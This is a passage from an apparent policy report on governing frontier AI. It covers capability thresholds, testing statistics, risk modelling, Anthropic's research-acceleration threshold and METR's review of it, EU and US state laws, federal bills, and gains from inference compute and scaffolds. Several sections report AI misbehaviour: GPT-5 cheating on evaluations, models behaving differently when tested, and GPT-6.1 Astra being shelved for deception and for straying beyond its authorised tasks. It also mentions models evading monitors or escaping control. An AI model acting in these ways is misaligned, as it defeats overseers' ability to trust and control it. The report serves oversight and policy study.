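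Ivanov doubts that the ratio would stay the same, since companies facing a limit would put more money into other methods. The estimate is therefore closer to an upper bound on the limit's effect than a forecast. Halving the pace of progress would still be a large effect, so Kaplan's first objection is a reason to add other measures to limits rather than give up on them.

Kaplan proposes tracking three other things alongside loss:

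- the finished model's overall capability, for example on the Epoch index;
- the model's ability to evade the systems that monitor it;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures, including those for models that the public can't use. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays provided for outside checks. The measures could also support a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a company wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to develop stronger AI. Faisal reports that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because of similar concerns.

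These measures are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but most of them become available only after a developer has trained the model, whereas loss gives an earlier warning. The speed-up in research may be the hardest measure to verify, because the evidence consists of trade secrets. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study estimating that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Auditors inside the company could see more, but the public would have to trust them.

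### Why 30 failures don't prove that a model is safe

When a dangerous-capability test goes well, the model fails the task. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice server 30 times, each attempt is independent, and every attempt fails. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^30

If a model's true success rate is 10%, the chance that it fails all 30 attempts is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The highest success rate consistent with 30 failures at 95% confidence is the value of p for which (1 − p)^30 = 0.05. This is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, so a model that never succeeded in the test could still succeed in about one attempt in ten.

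If every attempt fails, the highest plausible success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Testers would therefore need about 300 failures without a success to bring it down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. This is practical if a computer runs and marks each attempt, but not if each one requires a person in a laboratory.

A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 74% chance of failing all 30 attempts in the test. A criminal who ran it 100 times against similar servers would have a 63% chance of breaking into at least one. The danger depends on how easily the attacker can try again and whether a failed attempt alerts anyone. A low success rate is less dangerous for making a pathogen, where each attempt takes time and materials, than for a phishing campaign.

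The calculation covers only this task and this way of running the model. If the testers used a poor prompt, left out a tool that attackers have or stopped each attempt too soon, 3,000 failures would mostly reflect a weak set-up. Users collectively have far more time than testers to find better methods, so a report of failed attempts should describe the elicitation in enough detail for another team to try to improve on it.

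Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in use.

Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. In a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, another AI system read the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A model that finds the answer file instead of solving the problem gets a high score without the skill the test was meant to measure. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of reasons the results might be misleading. This made METR more confident in the results, but the check relied on the company's own answers.

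### From a score to an estimate of harm

Even an accurate capability score isn't an estimate of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes risk modelling as tracing the paths from a hazard to harm, then estimating how likely each path is and how bad the harm would be. A model's capability affects some steps on these paths, while attackers, defenders and chance affect the rest.

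Suppose a cyberattack needs three successes. The attacker has to find a flaw (a 20% chance), use it to break in (50%) and reach valuable data without being noticed (10%), where each chance assumes that the earlier steps worked. The attack succeeds with a probability of

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 1%

If a new model raises the chance of finding a flaw to 80%, the total rises to 4%. But defenders can use the same model to repair their software. If this lowers the chance of breaking in from 50% to 10%, the total falls to 0.8%, slightly below where it started. The model's score on a test of finding flaws is the same in both cases. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates for most of the real ones.

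Engineers have for decades estimated risk by breaking down a catastrophic failure into smaller events and giving each one a probability, as a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors did. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI does many kinds of work in uncontrolled settings, and its errors can be hard to notice, so no comparable list exists.

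Their paper compares two ways to deal with this. The first is to build specific scenarios and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. The second is to set risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. The network can show that later steps in an attack depend on earlier ones, and its estimates can be updated with new test results or incidents. But it needs many probabilities, which experts often find hard to estimate accurately.

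The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but it doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what it should mean. Two companies could therefore follow the code, get the same score on the same test and still reach different conclusions about the risk. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring each company to publish the scenario it used, the probabilities it assumed and the evidence for them, and to give the most sensitive details only to officials. Other experts could then challenge a specific assumption, such as the number of people likely to attempt an attack, instead of arguing about the final score.

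## Capability thresholds in company policies and law

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model's developer has to add safeguards or stop. Developers test a model to see whether it has reached that level. Anthropic published the first set of thresholds in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and notes that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

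### The parts of a threshold

A threshold needs a description of the ability, a test for it, someone to judge the result, and a consequence. For example, under an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a new model if its abilities were far enough below every threshold. Before deploying a model that had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place, called ASL-3 after the third of its AI safety levels. It also had to confirm with another assessment that the model didn't need even stronger safeguards.

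A threshold could instead limit risk. Aviation regulators do this when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), AI developers can't yet estimate such probabilities reliably because they have little historical data and their systems may fail in new ways. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, since capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than training compute is. But a capability threshold doesn't account for how people will use the model.

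The outcome can also depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a threshold covers any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of completing the steps of a biological attack. In the hypothetical trial described earlier, the success rate rose from 10% to 25%, but the trial was so small that the model might not have helped at all. If the developer has to add safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold, it would have to add them after this result. If a regulator instead has to prove that the model is above the threshold, the developer can release the model.

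### What three companies wrote about AI-accelerated research

Several companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research would bring every other dangerous ability sooner and leave less time to prepare. The table compares Anthropic's April 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*.

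| Threshold | Operative words | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI "doubling the rate of progress" | Analysis in published risk reports, with provision for outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | Like giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A new generation of models in "1/5th the wall-clock time" it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
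| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Tighter security and a review of the case for deployment |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" at similar cost | Tighter security still, and the same kind of review |

These thresholds differ widely. If AI tripled the pace of research at all three companies, Anthropic would pass its threshold, but OpenAI would not reach the speed that defines "Critical". Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a threefold increase was "substantial". OpenAI's "Critical" level also covers a research agent better than any human scientist, so the company could reach that level without reaching that speed.

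Each company judges its own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

A company can also change the consequence of reaching a threshold. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and clarified its definition of the research threshold in April. Version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by the company's own safety roadmap and its procedure for risk reports. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It adds that whether the change does any good will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Competitors with a firmer rule may now feel free to loosen it.

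### Anthropic's research threshold in practice

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in a confidential version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

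METR also did its own study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use at the company, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

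METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the increase was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this last difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

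Anthropic's threshold concerns the part of the acceleration that comes from AI. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. One simple way to combine the two figures is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

which is below two. The same calculation for the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. So even with 11 weeks of access, the evidence couldn't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

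Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows either kind of evidence. Relying on expectations gives an earlier warning, which is useful for a danger that could grow quickly, but outsiders can't check the forecast.

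Redactions make checking harder still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

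The episode is still fairly good evidence for outside review. METR corrected the impression left by the August report, and the company changed its public position within a week of METR's assessment. But the episode gives little support to the idea that a number makes a threshold easy to apply. The people with the best access disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached "a factor of 2", even though that wording is much more exact than "substantially accelerating".

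### The EU's route from capability to legal duties

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold by comparison with other models. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model can join the systemic-risk category in three ways:

- benchmarks and other technical methods show that it has high-impact capabilities;
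- it passes the compute threshold, which creates a presumption that it has them;
- the European Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. Benchmark results cover how autonomously the model can work, how well it adapts to new tasks, and which tools it can use.

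Annex XIII of the EU AI Act covers more than capability. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That criterion concerns how many firms could depend on the model, so it is closer to infrastructure-based regulation.

If a start-up trains an efficient model that matches the leading ones while staying below the compute threshold, the Commission can designate the model, but somebody first has to notice it and gather evidence. If a large company trains a model well above the threshold and the result is disappointing, the company still has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can submit arguments with the notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally doesn't pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the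 arguments, the stricter duties apply. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months, but needs new reasons.

Under this arrangement, the developer bears the burden of proof for a model with high training compute, and the Commission bears it for every other model. Because many capable models now need relatively little compute, the Commission may bear this burden much more often than legislators expected.

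The Act also leaves open which benchmarks should count. Pacchiardi and colleagues have proposed classifying models by their measured capabilities in four cognitive domains. This could identify an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but like other general measures, it wouldn't replace tests for specific dangers.

Once a model is in the category, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, to reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model from theft. The code of practice turns these duties into procedures for the companies that sign it. A signatory has to

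- define risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one tier that none of its models has reached;
- estimate when it expects to reach the next tier;
- decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, with a safety margin;
- send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release;
- use independent evaluators in most cases.

The developer defines the tiers, and the EU's AI Office reviews them. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability or order the developer to withdraw it. The EU doesn't require a licence before release, but it has more power to intervene afterwards than any American state.

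### What California, New York and Illinois require

AEI says the three American state laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They have nearly identical requirements and means of enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

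California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do when a model reaches one. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model.

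The state thus requires companies to set thresholds but lets them choose what those thresholds are. A company that doesn't follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A more cautious framework contains more commitments that a company could fail to meet, so the law gives companies some reason to commit to less.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The states differ mainly on audits and whistleblowers.

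| Duty or rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes, with stronger duties for large developers |
| Ban on local regulation | Yes | Not addressed | Yes |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires independent audits of AI companies' safety practices, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). Large developers in Illinois must also give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to the employee who raised one, and give the company's directors quarterly summaries (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

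Small differences in wording could change which incidents a law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from earlier in 2026. The draft omits the words "single incident", which appear in the state definitions of catastrophic risk. If a model helped with ten unrelated attacks that each killed ten people, the 100 deaths could meet the draft's definition but not the state one. The draft also counts some safety incidents in which nobody is harmed. In California, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a company could lose control of a model that breaks into another firm's computers and have no duty to report it under that provision.

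The case for this light approach is that governments know too little to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma, in which acting early could lock in rules that don't work and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Singer and colleagues, two of whom have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, call the law a first step and want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

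### Federal proposals as of December 2026

Members of Congress have put forward three major bills or drafts, and Anthropic has circulated a fourth. None is law. They differ most in who tests a model and who can stop its release.

| Proposal | Who judges capability | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
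| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations, whose findings inform the regulator | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal court, if the department petitions it |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It let the Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. It also overrode new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill. Trahan's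 revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the least prescriptive of the three congressional proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would turn the Trump administration's current informal practice into law.

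The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, published the draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would test models before internal use and again before release, and models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, with civil penalties for violations.

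The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, limit how fast capabilities grow or how much a developer puts into building them. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This would give Anthropic's research threshold a legal counterpart, and someone other than the company would decide what happens once the threshold is crossed. The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Anthropic's models kept improving at twice their earlier rate, they would progress as much in those 18 months as they would have in three years at the old rate.

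Anthropic's draft bill sets a much higher bar for stopping a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. AI companies could pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

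The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that the court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for the models.

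Court review protects companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons, and Hashim thinks fear of this explains much of the draft. But a court may take weeks to assess a new kind of evidence, and the draft reserves its strongest power for imminent dangers. The draft has better provisions than the original FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording that overrides state laws.

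A strict law can also fail for lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release binds companies only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to enforce it. Because there are roughly five frontier developers, it adds, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. As a rough guide to the effort, METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, for one risk at one company. Covering four risks at five companies in the same depth would take 550 person-weeks, or about 11 people working for a year. A government could afford that, but the people would be hard to recruit, and each company may release several models in that year.

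### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

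These are tendencies rather than capabilities. A rule based only on whether the model could help make a pathogen or break into a server wouldn't have stopped it for lying to its users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it is presumably at least as capable as its predecessor, which suggests that capability wasn't the reason the earlier model was held back.

State law would have added little. SB 53 requires developers to report deception only when a model uses it to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that finds deception in such a test and shelves the model may have nothing to report. The EU's code comes closer to covering such behaviour because it has developers assess propensities as well as capabilities. Under the SAFE AI Act, government standards could presumably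 cover behaviour too, and evaluators would see the model before OpenAI's own staff began to rely on it.

OpenAI stopped the release under its own rules, at some commercial cost, so voluntary standards can work. But no outside body could have required OpenAI to stop, and a competitor with lower standards could have released a similar model. Capability still matters in deciding how strict a behavioural standard should be, because a deceptive model that can barely write code is only a nuisance, while one that can find flaws in software could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

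### Objections and replies

Critics say that thresholds are too vague to enforce. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether a model resembles a "highly performant mid-career research engineer". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that without a common scale, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them and courts struggle to assign liability. It recommends that federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own safeguards, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities.

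A common scale would stop each company from choosing its own wording, but it wouldn't remove the need for judgement, as the dispute over Anthropic's factor of two shows. A very exact threshold, such as a score on a named benchmark, is also easier for developers to game and may be obsolete within months. It would probably be better to keep the description broad, publish the tests that count as evidence, and state who has to act when the evidence is unclear.

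Self-assessment is a more serious problem. In September 2026, ARI, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the Senate that the government, not AI companies, should set binding standards, and that independent audits should be mandatory. A company that judges its own model could lose revenue if it finds a danger. Defenders of the state laws reply that the companies hold much of the expertise, so a regulator that ignored them would make worse decisions. That is a good reason to have companies run tests and supply data, but not to let them make the final decision.

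The Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the independent audits required by Illinois law depend on a profession that doesn't exist yet. Demand may create one, since the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes on Anthropic's draft, expects auditors who certify themselves to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Licensing the auditors, or having a regulator assign and pay them, would weaken the incentive to be lenient. METR avoided that incentive by taking no payment, but few firms could work that way.

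Capability tests also come late. By the time a developer can test a finished model, someone may be able to steal it, staff may already be using it, and it may have escaped from a test environment. The usual remedy is to set an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level and to test during training. The EU's code adds forecasts of when a company will reach the next tier, and the SAFE AI Act adds testing before internal use. These measures shorten the delay but can't eliminate it if an ability appears suddenly. Regulators could use a developer's compute plans to decide when testing should start.

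Open-weight models are the hardest case because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The Commission can order a withdrawal, but that would remove only the official copy. Users can also strip out safeguards that worked in the developer's own tests. Release is effectively final, so testers should assess a version without its safeguards, after someone has tried to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. The EU exempts many open-source models from some duties, but not models with systemic risk.

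A developer that finds a dangerous capability can still keep the weights private and offer the model through an API, where it can monitor users and cut them off. A regulator can require this only of developers under its jurisdiction. An American licensing system couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, although it could restrict which American firms use the model. Such restrictions would do little to stop people from using the model to help make a pathogen, because those most likely to try wouldn't apply for permission.

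## Capability gained after training, and rules aimed at companies and deployed systems

A developer can test a model carefully before release and still learn too little about what people will later do with it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examine this problem in *Position* (June 2026). They call measures that depend on what a model can do, such as dangerous-capability tests, "model-level governance". These measures work only if the developer can find a dangerous ability in time. That becomes harder as more capability comes from non-model gains, meaning improvements from sources other than a better base model.

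Ordinary reinforcement learning by the developer doesn't count as a non-model gain, although the loss figures suggest that it adds a great deal, because it changes the model before the final tests and testers can measure its effect. Goemans and colleagues are concerned with what happens after those tests, when users can use more computing power at inference, build better software around the model, or combine it with assets that the testers never had.

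### More computing at inference

The main example is Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) got Qwen3-4B to match OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini on some tasks without changing Qwen3-4B's weights. Their method has four steps.

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
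2. It sees the question again with four of those answers, picked at random, and writes an improved one. It does this 16 times, which produces a new set of 16.
3. The second step repeats for ten rounds.
4. One answer from the last set, again picked at random, is the result.

No outside program checks which answers are right. The method can still work because a wrong answer may contain correct steps that the model can reuse.

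| Test | Single answer | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 44% | 73% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 27% | 48% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50% | 57% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 42% | 47% |

The gains were much larger in mathematics than in factual knowledge, so extra inference may help less with dangers that depend on specialist facts the model never learned. Also, o3-mini received no similar help in the comparison.

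The extra computing is cheap. Suppose each answer is 5,000 tokens long. The model writes about 160 answers, and reads four earlier ones (20,000 tokens) before each. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes roughly

160 × 25,000 × 2 × (4 × 10^9) = 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP

One H100 could do this in 80 seconds at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. Generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of that rate, answering the question would take less than 15 minutes. The EU's training threshold is about 300 million times this amount of compute.

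Suppose a law required safeguards for any model scoring at least 60% on the AIME test. A developer who tested Qwen3-4B with single answers would record 44% and could publish the weights. Once somebody published the recipe, anyone with a suitable chip could get 73% from the same model. Its training compute would be unchanged, and the developer couldn't recall the copies.

Testers can't solve this by adding a fixed allowance to every score, because the size of the gain depends on how the developer trained the model. Venkatraman and colleagues found that, in four out of five tests, the method worked worse with a version of Qwen3-4B trained with standard reinforcement learning than with the original.

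Extra inference also narrows the gap between the best proprietary models and open-weight ones. Goemans and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An attacker who can close the gap this way has less reason to try to get around a proprietary model's safeguards.

### Tools, scaffolds and restricted assets

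Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with a code browser, a debugger and other tools. It was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The tools let the model search through a program and check its guesses, so testing only the model's written answers would have understated what the system could do.

Google built Big Sleep itself, but many outside groups have built systems that look for flaws automatically. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for cyber espionage. Before release, a developer has to guess which scaffolds people will build, and it has far less time than its users to look for the best one. Scaffolds also cost much less than pretraining. A company can keep its weights secret, but once someone publishes a scaffold's design, anyone can copy it.

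Most products built on models don't create this problem. A language-learning app does nothing dangerous that its base model couldn't already do.

Restricted assets include classified data, undisclosed software flaws and government-only ranges for practising cyberattacks. Developers without access to these assets can't test their models with them. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. But they give no measured example involving classified material, so the evidence is weaker for restricted assets than for inference or tools. Few organisations hold such assets, and national security agencies could run some of the tests themselves.

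A further problem may come from continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it. A model that passed its tests in January could have lost some of its safety training by June. Most current language models don't learn this way, because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones.

### How much the base model still decides

Critics can reply that the base model still determines most of what a system can do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that Big Sleep and many other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) explain that the output of early language models was often too weak to justify extra attempts. Inference scaling became useful largely because base models improved.

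The Qwen3-4B experiments support this, since the method mostly made the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Over the ten rounds, the model's accuracy moved towards the share of questions for which at least one of its 16 answers was correct, and that share acted as a ceiling.

An attacker who keeps trying faces a similar limit. Repeated attempts can make up for a success rate of 1%, as in the earlier break-in example, but at 0.01% even 160 independent attempts give only a 1.6% chance of at least one success. The attacker also has to recognise the successful attempt.

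Goemans and colleagues reply that more people will be able to do dangerous things as cheap models improve, even if frontier models always stay ahead. This seems right for a known danger. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers only needs a system that is good enough for the job.

They therefore want to keep testing models but change what the tests measure. Testers would estimate what someone with a given budget could get from a model in a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of its ability. Developers would watch leaderboards, GitHub and social media for new methods and retest released models when one appeared. They could also forecast future gains. This is most promising for inference, because its benefits follow fairly regular curves, while better scaffolds are harder to predict.

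### Rules for deployed systems, agents and cloud services

Goemans and colleagues also propose four kinds of rule that don't centre on the model. Nine of the 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, a model developer that could benefit from sharing its responsibilities with other companies. This is less of a concern because their proposals would keep developers' existing duties.

| Rules for | What someone observes | Who acts | Main obstacles |
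|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | What a product can do with its tools | The company that built the product, with information from the model's developer | Finding the few risky products among a great many |
| Companies | Safety policies, staff, reporting channels and decisions | The developer, and a regulator if it has to register or get authorisation | Box-ticking, advantages for established firms, scattered development |
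| Agents | Agents' identities, permissions and dealings with each other | The companies that run agents and the platforms they use | Poor tests of how groups of agents behave |
| Cloud services | Customers' identities, dangerous content and unusual computing | The cloud company | Privacy law, confidential workloads, cost and coordination |

Rules aimed at companies and deployed systems combine elements of the infrastructure-based and capability-based approaches. They are meant to prevent harm from what a system can do, but they act through companies and cloud services that others depend on. Under these rules, a cloud company would matter not only because it might fail or supply a hostile state, but also because it could notice a customer using a model to develop a pathogen.

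Under rules for systems, a company whose coding assistant was much more capable than its base model would have to run its own dangerous-capability tests, while the language-learning app would be exempt. Someone would first have to work out which products needed testing, and the companies with the most capable products would have little reason to volunteer that theirs did.

Rules for agents cover problems that tests of a single model can't reveal, such as collusion between agents from different companies. Giving each agent a unique identifier would help investigators find out whose agent did what, and limiting agents' access would limit the damage they could do.

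Cloud companies could check the identities of customers who only run models, as has been proposed for those who train them. They could also scan for signs of misuse or look for sudden increases in computing use. Each signal is weak on its own, so Goemans and colleagues suggest combining them. If an automated filter flagged possible pathogen work and the customer's computing use also jumped, staff could inspect selected records, unless the activity fitted the verified customer's legitimate business.

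They doubt that misuse would always stand out, and the earlier example supports that doubt. Applying the ten-round method to 10,000 questions would take one H100 about nine days, or ten H100s less than a day. Many ordinary customers use more than that. Larger models would make misuse easier to detect, but customers who rent bare hardware may encrypt their work.

### Controls that AI services already have

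Some of the necessary technology already exists. In *Beyond Training*, a companion to the earlier study of hardware controls, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models while they run. The ratings rely mainly on product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter review of Amazon's. Fifteen of the 20 build on technology already used in commercial products. These include counting the tokens in each request, identifying accounts, filtering outputs, isolating an agent's tools from other systems and suspending customers.

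Companies use many of these mechanisms for billing and preventing abuse, so a legal duty to have them could take effect quickly. They are much less certain to stop a determined attacker. Ansari found 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against a state-level user. None was adequate against a state that ran the model on its own machines, where it would control the logs, filters and limits.

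These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

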